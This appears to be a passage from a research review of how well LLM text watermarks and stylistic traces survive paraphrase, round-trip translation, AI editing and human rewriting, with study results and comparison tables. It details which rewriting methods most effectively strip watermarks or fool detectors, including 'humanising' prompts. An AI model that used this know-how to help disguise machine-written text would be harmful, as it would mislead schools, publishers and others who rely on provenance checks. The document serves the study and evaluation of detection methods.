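Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, tested their own green-list watermark against machine paraphrase. They had LLaMA-7B, an open model, continue web articles with a green list that covered a quarter of the vocabulary (γ = 0.25, δ = 2), then paraphrased the output with each of two models. The first was GPT-3.5, a version of the model that then ran ChatGPT, with instructions to rewrite every sentence as an expert copy-editor would and to omit no crucial detail. The second was DIPPER, an 11-billion-parameter paraphrasing model from Krishna and colleagues. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set it to depart moderately from the original text.

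Before paraphrasing, the AUC was above 0.999. Paraphrasing passages of about 200 tokens lowered it by 0.05 to 0.15, leaving it above 0.85. For passages that started at 600 tokens, the AUC stayed above 0.9, even though DIPPER shortened them to about 500 tokens and GPT-3.5 to about 300. GPT-3.5 tended to summarise long inputs, even when asked to keep their length.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues attribute the watermark's survival to leaked fragments, the short runs of words that a paraphrase shares with its original. A long word often takes several tokens, so even one reused word can carry some of the signal. They also told GPT-3.5 not to repeat any pair of neighbouring words from the original, but that prompt was less effective than the ones they kept.

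If the leaked fragments raise the share of green tokens from γ to γ(1 + ε), the number of tokens a detector needs is

T = z²(1 − γ) / (ε²γ)

For γ = 0.25 and a threshold of z = 4, this comes to 48/ε². Detecting a paraphrase with 35% green tokens (ε = 0.4) takes 300 tokens, and detecting one with 30% (ε = 0.2) takes 1,200. Kirchenbauer and colleagues conclude that paraphrase raises the amount of text a detector needs but does not remove the watermark completely. A long report or a website full of articles may contain enough text, but a 200-word email does not.

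They also made watermarks with a wide context window less vulnerable to paraphrase. Their version uses the key to assign a number to each token in a four-token window, then sets the green list from the smallest number alone. If a rewrite removes two of the four tokens, the token with the smallest number still has a 50% chance of surviving. After GPT-3.5 paraphrased the text, this watermark was easier to detect than the standard version with a one-token window, while a four-token version that depended on every token performed poorly. The steep losses that the dilution formula predicts for wide windows therefore apply only to designs that depend on every token in the window.

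### Marked passages inside human text

People also paste a model's paragraphs into their own documents. To imitate this, Kirchenbauer and colleagues inserted 150 watermarked tokens into human-written text to make a 600-token passage. The 450 human tokens add nothing to the surplus of green tokens but double the standard deviation, so z is half what it would be for the 150 tokens alone.

For this mixture, Kirchenbauer and colleagues report an AUC above 0.95 in their list of contributions but below 0.85 in their discussion of the experiment. They varied the number of insertions and the version of the watermark, which might account for the difference, but they do not explain it. For 200-token passages with the same share of watermarked text, they report an AUC below 0.7.

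A detector can avoid much of the dilution by searching for the stretch of text with the highest z-score instead of scoring the whole document. Kirchenbauer and colleagues named this search WinMax. It needs a higher threshold because it tests many stretches. In these experiments, it did about as well as the ordinary score in most mixtures and much better when only 10% of the document was watermarked.

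The experiments also compared watermarking with archiving, in which a provider stores everything its model writes and checks suspect text against those records. Archiving matched or beat watermarking on machine paraphrases. It did worse on documents that mixed human and model text, because the more human text surrounds a stored passage, the less the document resembles it.

Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, describe a watermark from Meta that uses the Gumbel method with two alternating keys, and a more elaborate search for marked passages. They placed 400 watermarked tokens from Qwen3.5-27B, a 2026 model, in Wikipedia text of increasing length. A test on the whole document was no longer significant at the 1% level beyond about 4,000 tokens. The search still gave a p-value below 0.0001 at 12,000 tokens, where one token in thirty was watermarked.

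Scattering the passage made detection harder. In an 8,000-token document, the search found the 400 tokens when they were split into up to three pieces, but five pieces of 80 tokens were too short to detect. The search covers roughly 500 overlapping windows in a document of that length, and it has to discount each finding for the number of combinations that could have occurred by chance.

The marked passages in these mixtures were exact copies, and Sander and colleagues chose sampling settings that made the watermark stronger than usual. Their results therefore apply to someone who pastes a model's paragraphs unchanged. Short answers may carry little signal even before editing. When they asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, for answers of 50 to 150 words in five languages, they detected 63.3% of the unedited answers at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

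### Why later tests found less

Other researchers report much lower figures for the same kind of watermark. Chang, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *POSTMARK*, had GPT-3.5 paraphrase texts one sentence at a time and counted how many they could still detect at a false positive rate of 1%. For a green-list watermark with a window of one, they detected between 16% and 75% of the paraphrased texts, depending on the model and the task.

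Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. If detection scores follow bell curves, an AUC of 0.9 corresponds to a detection rate of about 30% at a false positive rate of 1%, and an AUC of 0.85 to about 20%. One study could therefore report an AUC above 0.85 while another reports that most paraphrases escape detection, even for the same watermark. In *Revisiting the Robustness of Watermarking to Paraphrasing Attacks*, Rastogi and Pruthi (2024) tested Unigram texts after a strong paraphrase by DIPPER. They detected 92.1% at a false positive rate of 10%, but only 62.8% at 1%. A website sorting spam might accept a 10% false positive rate, but a school could not.

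The strength of the paraphrase also affects detection. Rastogi and Pruthi ran DIPPER at mild and strong settings on the same 200-token passages. At a false positive rate of 1%, Unigram's detection rate fell from 99.3% to 88.7% after the mild paraphrase and to 62.8% after the strong one. By an automatic measure, both versions stayed close to the original in meaning.

The model that wrote the text may make an even larger difference. Chang and colleagues compared plain Llama-3-8B with the version that Meta tuned to follow instructions. On the same task, the plain model had an average entropy of 3.6 bits per token and the tuned one 1.6. Paraphrase reduced the green list's detection rate from 100% to 74.8% on the plain model's texts and from 98.2% to 21.6% on the tuned model's. The Gumbel method's detection rate on the tuned model's texts fell from 99.6% to 4.8%.

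A detection rate near 100% on unedited text is a poor guide to how much signal a watermark can lose before detection fails. Chatbots are all tuned, but Kirchenbauer and colleagues ran their machine-paraphrase tests mainly on an untuned model, so their results probably overstate how detectable a chatbot's watermark would be after paraphrase.

Sadasivan and colleagues fed a paraphraser's output back into it several times and found that detection kept getting worse. If every pass left half the signal, three passes would leave an eighth, and the text would have to be 64 times as long to compensate. Later passes may do less damage than the first, because a name or technical term that has survived one rewriting is likely to survive the next.

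Sadasivan and colleagues also argued that an ideal paraphraser, one able to choose from all texts with the same content, would remove a watermark. Kirchenbauer and colleagues replied that nobody had demonstrated such a paraphraser, and that even GPT-3.5 had failed to remove the watermark from the output of the weaker LLaMA-7B. Both positions are compatible with the data, since every test found some signal left, but most found too little for a detector to identify a short text.

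All these figures are for ordinary paraphrase. Rewriting aimed at the watermark removes more of the signal, and in Rastogi and Pruthi's experiments it brought detection below 10%.

### Marking meaning instead of words

A paraphrase changes the words of a text but keeps the meaning, so several groups have tried to attach the watermark to the meaning. Most of their designs use an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

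The semantic-invariant robust watermark (SIR) by Liu and colleagues still favours certain tokens, but chooses them by the meaning of the preceding text. Suppose the original has "the reopening of the old bridge" and the paraphrase has "opening the old bridge again". The text before "bridge" means nearly the same in both, so the favoured tokens should be nearly the same, and "bridge" can still count as evidence of the watermark.

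This repairs only half the damage. If the paraphraser replaces "postponed" with "put off", the original token is gone, and the new words are on the list only by chance. At best, SIR should therefore survive about as well as Unigram, whose list never changes. In Rastogi and Pruthi's tests it did worse, with detection falling from 93.3% to 45.5% after the mild paraphrase and to 24.0% after the strong one.

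SIR was also meant to be harder to learn than a fixed list, because the words it favours change with the context. Rastogi and Pruthi found that these words hardly changed on kinds of text unlike Liu and colleagues' training examples. An outsider could work them out almost as easily as with Unigram, which makes the watermark easier to remove and to forge. A similar scheme, Adaptive Text Watermark, worked better on unfamiliar text, so the weakness may come from how SIR was trained rather than from varying the favoured words with context.

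SemStamp, by Hou and colleagues, watermarks whole sentences. It uses a key to divide the space of possible meanings into regions and label some of them valid. The model generates candidates for each next sentence until one falls in a valid region, and the detector later counts the sentences in valid regions. A paraphrase should stay close to the original in meaning, and so usually in the same region. Generation takes more computing time because the model discards many candidates. A later version, k-SemStamp, draws the regions around natural clusters of meaning, which should leave fewer sentences near a border.

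A text has far fewer sentences than tokens, so sentences also supply much less evidence. If a quarter of the regions are valid and a text has ten sentences, the detector needs at least seven valid sentences to keep the false positive rate below 1%. A paraphrase that moves four of ten valid sentences into invalid regions therefore defeats it. Merging or splitting sentences can also defeat it. *AliMark* (2026) presents a sentence-level watermark whose detector tries out such mergers and splits, and reports better results than earlier methods on book summaries, web text and question answering.

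Chang and colleagues' PostMark needs no access to the model at all. It works on a finished text:

1. An embedding model turns the text into a list of numbers.
2. A secret table assigns every word in a vocabulary to the embedding of some random document. PostMark selects the words whose entries lie closest to the text's embedding, then drops those that would be most out of place.
3. A second model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, rewrites the text so that it contains the selected words.

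At the usual setting, the list of words to insert is 12% as long as the text, so a 200-word article gets 24 words. To check a text, the detector computes its embedding, rebuilds the list and counts how many of the listed words appear in the text, accepting close synonyms. A paraphrase should barely change the embedding, so the detector should recover nearly the same list. Many of the inserted words should still be in the text in some form.

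Across five models and three kinds of text, Chang and colleagues detected at least 96% of PostMark texts before paraphrase and 46% to 73% afterwards. PostMark did better than Unigram on all four combinations of tuned model and task where they could compare the two. On OPT-1.3B, an old untuned model, both Unigram and the Gumbel method did better than PostMark. The advantage of marking meaning therefore seems to depend on how little room the model leaves for a token-level watermark. PostMark does not need that room because it adds words after the model has finished writing.

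The inserted words make the texts longer, though readers could not reliably pick them out. Chang and colleagues found that all the relatively robust watermarks they examined, including PostMark, made texts less factually accurate. Unigram and the Gumbel method had other drawbacks at their most robust settings, mainly repetitive prose.

The table shows the results that are closest to comparable. For the news texts, Chang and colleagues took the figures for SIR and both versions of SemStamp from Hou and colleagues' paper because they could not get the code to run. Differences of a few points between those rows mean little.

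| Study | Watermark | Text | Paraphraser | False positive rate | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchenbauer and colleagues | Green list | Web text, about 200 tokens | GPT-3.5 or DIPPER | All rates (AUC) | > 0.999 | > 0.85 |
| Kirchenbauer and colleagues | Green list | Web text, 600 tokens before rewriting | GPT-3.5 or DIPPER | All rates (AUC) | > 0.999 | > 0.9 |
| Rastogi and Pruthi | Unigram | Wikipedia text, 200 tokens | DIPPER, mild | 1% | 99.3% | 88.7% |
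| Rastogi and Pruthi | Unigram | Wikipedia text, 200 tokens | DIPPER, strong | 1% | 99.3% | 62.8% |
| Rastogi and Pruthi | SIR | Wikipedia text, 200 tokens | DIPPER, strong | 1% | 93.3% | 24.0% |
| Chang and colleagues | Green list | News, untuned model | GPT-3.5 | 1% | 99.2% | 40.8% |
| Chang and colleagues | Unigram | News, untuned model | GPT-3.5 | 1% | 98.8% | 77.2% |
| Chang and colleagues | SIR | News, untuned model | GPT-3.5 | 1% | 99.4% | 24.7% |
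| Chang and colleagues | SemStamp | News, untuned model | GPT-3.5 | 1% | 93.9% | 33.9% |
| Chang and colleagues | k-SemStamp | News, untuned model | GPT-3.5 | 1% | 98.1% | 55.5% |
| Chang and colleagues | PostMark | News, untuned model | GPT-3.5 | 1% | 98.2% | 67.2% |
| Chang and colleagues | Unigram | Wikipedia text, tuned model | GPT-3.5 | 1% | 99.6% | 41.4% |
| Chang and colleagues | PostMark | Wikipedia text, tuned model | GPT-3.5 | 1% | 99.4% | 46.4% |

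A watermark that survives rewording also survives malicious rewording. If someone changes the bridge story to say that the engineers found no cracks, most of the meaning and words remain, and the detector may still attribute the false version to the provider's model. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, describes this as a basic trade-off in which robust watermarks are more open to forgery. Meaning-based designs also require the provider to run an additional model that computes embeddings, which is why Sander and colleagues left them out of their comparison.

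Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, watermark text by adding a small fixed pattern to the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, while it writes. To check a text, they run it through the same model and have a classifier search the activations for signs of the pattern. After DIPPER paraphrased the text, this method separated AI text from human text better than a green list did, especially on open-ended writing.

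The classifier did slightly worse when Ardoin and colleagues also paraphrased the human texts, so part of its success may come from general traces of machine writing. Only someone with access to the model's internals can run the check.

### Translation and the newest tests

Translating watermarked English text into German leaves almost none of the original tokens for a detector to check, so researchers usually test a round trip, from English into another language and back. This restores many of the original words because both translations tend to choose the most common equivalents.

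*Vaporizer* (Ng, Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) tested round-trip translation through French, German and Spanish on Unigram-watermarked texts generated from 100 prompts. Translation lowered the average z-score from 8.43 to between 6.0 and 6.5. Three automatic paraphrasers lowered it more, to averages between 0.9 and 4.2.

Ng and colleagues counted a watermark as removed only if the z-score fell below zero. By that standard, translation removed the watermark in 4–5% of the texts. A working detector uses a much higher threshold. The translated texts had median z-scores of 6.2 to 6.3, so a detector using the threshold of z = 6 that Zhao and colleagues set for Unigram would miss nearly half of them.

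The same caution applies to their results for Google's SynthID-Text. After translation, 2% to 3% of texts had an average watermark score below 0.5, and after the most damaging paraphraser, 14% did. But 0.5 is the average for unwatermarked texts, so about half of such texts should score above it. A text could lose nearly all of its watermark and still score above 0.5, so the share of texts that do is not a detection rate.

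Outsiders have to run such tests on the open-source version of SynthID-Text. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, a 2025 paper that evaluates the watermark on Google's open Gemma-2 model, explains that Gemini's own check returns a yes or no without a score. Nobody outside Google can therefore see how far an edit has weakened the signal.

A payload, a message of several bits, is harder to preserve than evidence that a watermark is present, because the detector has to recover all of it. *ArcMark* (2026) tests a 24-bit payload, enough for about 17 million different messages, by translating 10%, 20% or 30% of the sentences into French and back. Even at 30%, ArcMark recovered the message more accurately than BiMark, an earlier design, did from untouched text. The test is mild, because at least two thirds of the sentences usually stayed exactly as the model had written them.

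Recent watermarks are still difficult to detect after full paraphrase. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) introduces a watermark for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of their many sub-networks. The route determines which positions carry the mark, and a green list determines which tokens the model favours there. Changing the words disturbs both the routes and the green tokens. After a paraphrase by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the detection rate was 34.9% for the OLMoE model and 57.0% for a DeepSeek model, while the detector flagged at most 1.1% of unmarked texts paraphrased the same way. On a similarity scale from 0 for unrelated texts to 1 for identical ones, the paraphrases scored 0.63 against their originals, compared with 0.13 for two answers by the same model to the same prompt.

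Those rates are in the same range as those Chang and colleagues measured two years earlier with GPT-3.5. Qwen2.5-7B is a small model from 2024, and none of these experiments used a current frontier model as the paraphraser. A frontier model could probably reword a text more thoroughly when asked. It may also be better at changing only the weak sentences when asked to do so, which would preserve more of the watermark than a paraphrase by GPT-3.5.

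## Experiments on stylistic traces after machine rewriting

Paraphrasing is less likely to remove a stylometric trace than a watermark, because the trace appears at every level of a text, from single words to the order of the argument. A second model that rewrites the text may keep some of the first model's stylistic habits, and the habits it adds may be similar.

### What the traces consist of

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, found that GPT-4o, asked to continue human texts, used present participial clauses 5.3 times as often as the human authors did. One of its sentences has two: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." It made a "that" clause the subject of a sentence 2.6 times as often, and used agentless passives, which don't name who acted, only about half as often. The words it overused appeared in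 every kind of text. "Tapestry" appeared in 23% of its continuations and "amidst" in 27%, and both words stand out more in a news report than in a novel.

Much of this style seems to come from the training that teaches a model to follow instructions. The untuned versions of Llama 3 used most of the features at close to human rates, while the tuned versions departed from human rates in much the same way as GPT-4o. Such training may therefore make a chatbot easier to recognise by its style, though it also tends to weaken watermarks.

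An analysis in *The Economist*, quoted by the blogger Gruber (2026), found that chatbots write longer sentences than people, with fewer commas and semicolons and hardly any brackets. It also found that after the latest updates, only Claude still used more em-dashes than human writers, and ChatGPT used markedly fewer. A single model release can therefore make both a list of telltale signs and a classifier trained on older output out of date.

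### What another model's rewriting leaves

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to five chatbots from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a neural network on 10,000 answers from each, and it correctly identified the chatbot behind 97.1% of new answers. They then altered the answers in various ways, using GPT-4o mini for the rewriting, and trained and tested a new classifier on each altered version.

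| Version of the answers | Correctly identified (guessing: 20%) |
|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% |
| Without punctuation and formatting | 95.1% |
| The same, with the words shuffled | 88.9% |
| The same, with the letters shuffled | 39.1% |
| Formatting only, with the text blanked out | 73.1% |
| Paraphrased | 91.4% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% |

Shuffling the words reduced the classifier's accuracy only slightly, so much of the trace lies in a model's choice of words rather than their order. The classifier also identified the source of more than nine in ten answers after they were translated into Chinese, which suggests that word choice isn't the whole trace. A watermark detector would have had almost nothing to check in these translations. All five sets of answers went through the same translator, which gave them the same new traits, so whatever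 still distinguished them must have come from the originals.

Sun and colleagues conclude that meaning matters more than exact wording. When they had a language model compare the answers, it described ChatGPT's as detailed, with plenty of background, and Claude's as brief and limited to the main points. A faithful translation keeps such differences, including in how many points an answer makes and how it opens.

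The experiment cannot fully separate content from other features that survive a rewrite. A model's favourite word can survive translation as its equivalent, as when "tapestry" becomes the Chinese word for tapestry. Headings and lists may also have survived, since the prompts for paraphrase and translation did not ask for plain text. Formatting is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the classifier also performed well above chance in a parallel test on four untuned models, which produce little formatting. It identified the source of 87.3% of the original texts, 71.7% of the paraphrases and 74.0% of the translations, compared with 25% for guessing.

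The summaries are better evidence about content. Summarizing an answer in one paragraph removes its layout and most of its detail, but accuracy is still 58.1%, almost three times the rate for guessing. The content a model includes seems to be part of its signature, though a much weaker part than its wording and layout together.

Each classifier was trained on texts rewritten in the same way as its test texts, so these figures measure how much information remains for someone who knows how the text was rewritten. They don't show how often a detector would succeed in ordinary use. The classifier also had to choose among five known models. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the training data, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT.

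A model's style can also pass to a second model that learns from its output. Sun and colleagues trained one copy of an untuned Qwen model on answers by Llama and another on answers by Gemma. A classifier could tell the two copies apart 98.9% of the time.

### Rewriting AI text and polishing human text

Much research on machine editing starts from text that a person wrote, which is also how many people use chatbots. In an OpenAI study of ChatGPT conversations, about two thirds of the writing requests asked it to modify the user's own text. Experiments that start from human text measure how much of a trace an AI editor adds, not how much of an existing trace survives its edits. The two can differ greatly even with the same editing prompts.

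In *EditLens*, Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) had three chatbots edit human texts from before 2022, using 303 prompts such as "Fix any mistakes" and "Make it more descriptive". For each text, they computed how far the edit had moved its embedding. They then trained a model to estimate that distance from the edited version alone. The resulting detector, EditLens, gives a score from 0 for purely human text to 1 for purely AI text.

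One AI edit raised a human text's EditLens score, which measures how artificial the text appears, by 0.38 on average. In a test on 412 AI-written texts, one AI edit lowered the score by only 0.05. The second model had replaced some machine habits with others, so machine rewriting can blur which model wrote a text while leaving it recognisable as AI text. Human edits lowered the score of AI text much more, by 0.33 on average.

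*MixDetect* (2026), which scores AI editing word by word, reports the same pattern. Its score barely changed when one person edited another's text, which suggests that it responds to AI involvement rather than revision in general.

In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) looked for the cause of this difference. They compared human texts with texts from eight AI models, about 45,000 in all, across five kinds of writing, such as Wikipedia articles and Reddit stories. They also had three of the models edit 1,000 human texts under 31 prompts, which yielded 273,420 edited versions. They computed 14 simple features for every text.

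Lexical diversity and word entropy marked AI writing most consistently. Lexical diversity, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, was about two standard deviations higher in AI texts. Word entropy, here a measure of how evenly a text uses its vocabulary, was about one standard deviation higher. A classifier using all 14 features separated human from AI text with 91.7% accuracy. Text from some models was harder to detect. Accuracy was 99.1% for Qwen-2.5-7B, but 79.5% for GPT-oss-120B and 78.6% for the newer GPT-5.4-mini.

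Higher diversity within individual texts can be consistent with the finding in *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* that models use a smaller vocabulary than people, because that study counted words across whole collections. A model can avoid repeating itself within each story and still use the same words in a thousand stories. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) did find lower diversity within individual AI reviews of scientific papers. But those reviews averaged 194 to 516 words, depending on the model, against 155 for human reviewers, and the ratio of different words to all words falls as a text gets longer. Shan and colleagues checked for this by comparing only texts of similar length, and lexical diversity remained the most informative feature.

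AI editing did not reproduce the footprint of AI-generated text. It raised lexical diversity only slightly and lowered word entropy, each by about a quarter of a standard deviation of the changes. The 14 features separated AI-edited from AI-generated text with an AUC of 0.98, but AI-edited from human text with an AUC of only 0.80. In a three-way classification, 31.9% of edited texts were misclassified as human and 5.5% as AI-generated. *Human vs. LLM Creativity* found a similar pattern with a different measure of diversity. In one group of texts, AI writing scored 191, human writing 97 and AI-assisted writing 99.

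Shan and colleagues also report that editing sharply reduced the share of content words, and they treat this drop as the main sign of an AI editor. This finding is doubtful because their breakdowns by type of edit and kind of writing mostly show increases.

AI editing leaves traces in the wording. "Notably" was 27 times as common in the edited texts as in the human ones, and "consequently" 21 times. Unlike the 14 features, EditLens takes into account which words a text contains. A public version of it separated edited from human text with an AUC of 0.97. It was worse than the 14 features at separating edited from generated text, with an AUC of 0.85. The most plausible explanation is that AI editing changes the vocabulary but keeps much of the human author's content and organisation.

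According to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), LLMs asked to make minimal edits to human essays cut pronouns by 31–56% and increased adjectives by 40–87%, whereas human revisers typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. Scientific prose seems to change less. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), a regression on linguistic features separated original from AI-improved text with an AUC of only 0.65. Scientists already write impersonally, so AI editors may have fewer personal touches to remove.

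### Detecting a light polish

Many detectors classify text only as human or AI, and neither label fits polished text well. In *Almost AI, Almost Human*, Saha and Feizi (2025) had five models polish 300 human texts to different degrees, from "extremely minor" changes to major ones. They ran the resulting polished versions, about 14,700 in total, through 12 detectors. Most detectors had false positive rates of 1–8% on the unpolished human texts.

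Those rates rose steeply after even a slight polish. GLTR, a detector that measures how predictable each word is, flagged 6.8% of the untouched texts and 40.9% of those with extremely minor changes by GPT-4o. Among the commercial detectors, ZeroGPT flagged 32.3% of the texts with extremely minor changes by Llama-2-7B, Pangram 42.6% and GPTZero 64.7%.

Heavier polishing often made little difference to how many texts were flagged. A detector based on the RoBERTa language model flagged 47.7% of texts after minor polishing and 52.0% after major polishing. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 10.1% when the instruction was to change 1% of the words, and 9.6% when it was to change 75%. A flag from such a detector is therefore very weak evidence of how much of the writing an AI did.

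Saha and Feizi also conclude that detectors penalise people who use older or smaller models, because the detectors flagged Llama-2-7B's light edits more often than those of newer models. Another explanation is that Llama-2-7B made larger changes than instructed. Saha and Feizi discarded versions whose meaning had drifted too far from the original, which removed nearly 40% of Llama-2-7B's attempts but only about 2% of GPT-4o's. The remaining versions may still have included such changes.

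Training detectors on edited text helps considerably. In Thai and colleagues' test, detectors had to classify texts as human, AI-edited or AI-generated. EditLens, which was trained on edited text, was right in 90.2% of cases, compared with 74.7% for GPTZero and 73.0% for Pangram. Three of the four researchers are affiliated with Pangram's maker, and the test texts came from the same sources as the training data. EditLens's F1 score fell from 0.90 to 0.87 on emails, which it had not trained on, and to 0.85 on texts by an unfamiliar model. Very light edits remained difficult to detect. In Shan and colleagues' tests, the public version of EditLens recognised 98.9% of texts in which an AI had changed 60–80% of the words, but only 46.8% of those in which it had changed up to 20%.

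### Expert readers and disguised articles

People who know chatbots well can recognise rewritten AI text without any software. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, collected 150 articles from American newspapers and magazines and had models write a counterpart to each, with the same title and a similar length. Five freelancers who often used chatbots for writing judged all 300 without special training or feedback.

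The articles came in five batches of 60. In one, the AI articles had gone through an extra round of paraphrasing. In another, a model wrote articles meant to pass for human, following a guidebook that Russell and colleagues had compiled from the readers' explanations of what gave AI text away. This "humanising" happened as the model wrote each article, not in a later rewrite. The table gives the share of AI articles detected, with the readers deciding by majority vote.

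| Detector | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-Pro | o1-Pro, humanised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five expert readers | 100% | 100% | 96.7% | 100% |
| Pangram | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90.0% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 100% | 76.7% | 46.7% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 100% | 56.7% | 86.7% | 23.3% |
| Binoculars | 100% | 60.0% | 73.3% | 6.7% |

The readers misjudged one of 300 articles. They never voted that a human article was AI, and they made no mistakes on the batch written by Claude. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, which depend on how predictable the words are to a language model, lost about 40 percentage points after paraphrase, while the two commercial classifiers lost none. Paraphrase thus removed much of the evidence from word predictability but left plenty of other evidence. Each figure is based on only 30 AI articles, so even a perfect result is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about one in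 ten.

Vocabulary was the readers' most common cue, mentioned in 53% of explanations, followed by sentence structure in 36%. Readers also noticed the "not only … but also" pattern, lists of exactly three items, vaguely optimistic endings, and quotations in which every expert spoke the same way. First names were sometimes a clue, since 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's included someone named Emily or Sarah.

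Paraphrasing seems to have made the vocabulary more conspicuous. The readers mentioned it in 88% of their correct explanations for paraphrased articles, compared with 70% for GPT-4o articles that weren't paraphrased. The model that did the paraphrasing probably added more of the words it tends to use. Humanising reduced mentions of vocabulary from 57% to 42%, but it left other cues and introduced new ones, such as calling people "Dr." or "Prof." unusually often.

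Individual readers were less reliable than the majority. One took contractions and slang as signs of a human author and detected none of the humanised articles. The others detected 87–100% of them, though one of these readers also flagged 23% of the human articles in that batch. Even with the guidebook in its prompt, GPT-4o detected only 3.3% of the humanised articles, though it detected all the paraphrased ones.

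These readers are not typical. Russell and colleagues began with five people, found one who detected AI text almost perfectly, and recruited four more with a similar background. The four original readers who rarely used chatbots for writing detected 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about half of the human ones, which is close to guessing. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (Kirichenko, 2026) reviews a Japanese survey in which participants recognised human text as human only 31.5% of the time.

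### Genre, task and first language

A detector may distinguish human from AI text by genre rather than by authorship. If all the human examples are forum posts and all the AI examples are reports, a program can separate them perfectly by learning the features of a report. Strict editorial rules can also make a person's writing more uniform, so a detector may misclassify it as AI text.

Kirichenko used 1,882 Russian documents to test how much the brief alone could change a detector's score. Four models wrote 1,079 of them, covering 45 tasks under each of three briefs: a neutral one, one with strict editorial rules, and one that told the model to avoid typical features of machine text. The other 803 were human texts from before 2022. To isolate the effect of the brief, Kirichenko compared texts that the same model wrote for the same task under different briefs.

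After models were told to avoid machine features, their texts scored as less machine-like on a style index, a trained classifier and a measure of word predictability, but slightly more machine-like when a language model acted as judge. The changes were small, at −1.8 points out of 100 on the index and +0.5 on the judge's scale. Formatting lowered the index by 3.4 points while the other features raised it by 1.7, so apart from formatting, the texts became more machine-like by this measure.

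The comparison of human and machine texts casts more doubt on detectors in general, because a near-perfect score on a corpus like this does not show that a program has learned how models write. A classifier that knew only which website or model channel each document came from reached a median AUC of 1.0, slightly better than the 0.997 of a classifier using 22 style features. The source-only classifier then labelled every human text from an unfamiliar website as machine-written. Genre alone gave an AUC of 0.667.

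Several of the experiments above address this objection well by comparing similar texts. Reinhart and colleagues compared human and AI continuations of the same text, and Russell and colleagues matched articles by title. Sun and colleagues gave every model the same prompts and used no human text, so differences between human and machine sources could not have helped their classifier. In a test with four smaller tuned models, its accuracy stayed between 88% and 99% when they trained it on one collection of prompts and tested it on another. Shan and colleagues obtained 93–96% accuracy within each kind of writing.

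These controls make it unlikely that genre explains the whole trace, but they do not make a detector safe to use on unfamiliar material. When Reinhart and colleagues applied their classifiers to scientific abstracts by GPT-3.5, accuracy dropped significantly, and the classifiers trained on untuned models did no better than guessing. Genre is also part of the trace, because tuned models write in a dense, noun-heavy style even when asked to continue casual speech. People with good reasons to write densely, such as lawyers and scientists, may therefore look more like models.

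Matching by topic does not address the concern that detectors mislabel the work of non-native writers. Kirichenko's review cites a comparison in which 16 detectors labelled essays by learners of English as machine-written more often than other essays. The human articles in Russell and colleagues' test came from professional American publications, so they provide no evidence about learners. Kirichenko suggests that part of the gap may come from the conditions under which these groups usually write, such as having to follow a fixed template, but the Russian experiment did not test this.

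Comparisons of the same text before and after rewriting are less vulnerable to all these problems, because the topic and task stay the same. Thai and colleagues' figure of −0.05 for AI-edited AI text comes from such a comparison. They also generated the AI texts to match human originals, so EditLens could not have separated AI texts from human ones by subject alone.

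## Experiments in which people do the rewriting

Researchers have tested human rewriting much less than machine paraphrase because paying people to rewrite text is slow and expensive. The studies that hired people gave them very different goals, from erasing a watermark to making a chatbot's draft sound like their own writing, and the goal affects which statistical signatures survive.

### Fourteen writers against a watermark

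Kirchenbauer and colleagues ran the most direct test as part of their reliability study. They recruited 14 computer science graduate students, both native and non-native English speakers, and gave each a different set of watermarked answers to questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Vicuna, a tuned version of LLaMA-7B, had written the answers, with instructions to use 200 to 300 words.

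The students knew that each answer contained an invisible pattern. They had to reword the answer until nobody could detect the pattern, while keeping the meaning and the length. The original stayed on the left half of the screen while they typed on the right. They had about ten minutes per answer and could use a dictionary but no AI tools. They competed for three $100 gift cards.

The watermark used a green list with γ = 0.25 and δ = 4. The machine tests had used δ = 2, but Vicuna's answers left fewer open word choices, so the watermark had to be stronger. From 2,758 questions, Kirchenbauer and colleagues selected 60 answers longer than 200 tokens and with z-scores above 9, to give the students plenty of signal to remove. They checked that the rewrites kept the meaning with an automatic similarity score, on which 0.7 counts as an expert paraphrase, and every student scored well above 0.7.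 Such a score can miss a dropped detail, but it would have been low for anyone who simply wrote something else.

The students removed most of the signal but not all of it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues combined each writer's answers and tracked the z-score as the text grew. On average, it passed 4 after about 800 tokens. They give the false positive rate at that threshold as 1 in 100,000, though z = 4 corresponds to about 3 in 100,000. If an answer has about 300 tokens, the detector needed nearly three rewritten answers by the same person to reach z = 4. A single answer would have an average z-score of only about 2.4.

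A 300-token answer with a z of 9 has about 47% green tokens, compared with the 25% expected by chance. An 800-token text reaches z = 4 with only 31%. Since every original scored above 9, the students' average rewrite kept about a quarter of the surplus over chance, or less. Replacing half of the tokens at random would weaken a watermark with a one-token window by about the same amount.

Writers differed widely. Two left enough of the pattern for detection after about 250 tokens. The length needed is inversely proportional to the square of the surplus, so those two kept less than twice the average writer's surplus. Writer 13 was the main exception in the other direction, a strong paraphraser who also submitted too little text for the score to reach the threshold. Another student finished too few answers for a fair comparison.

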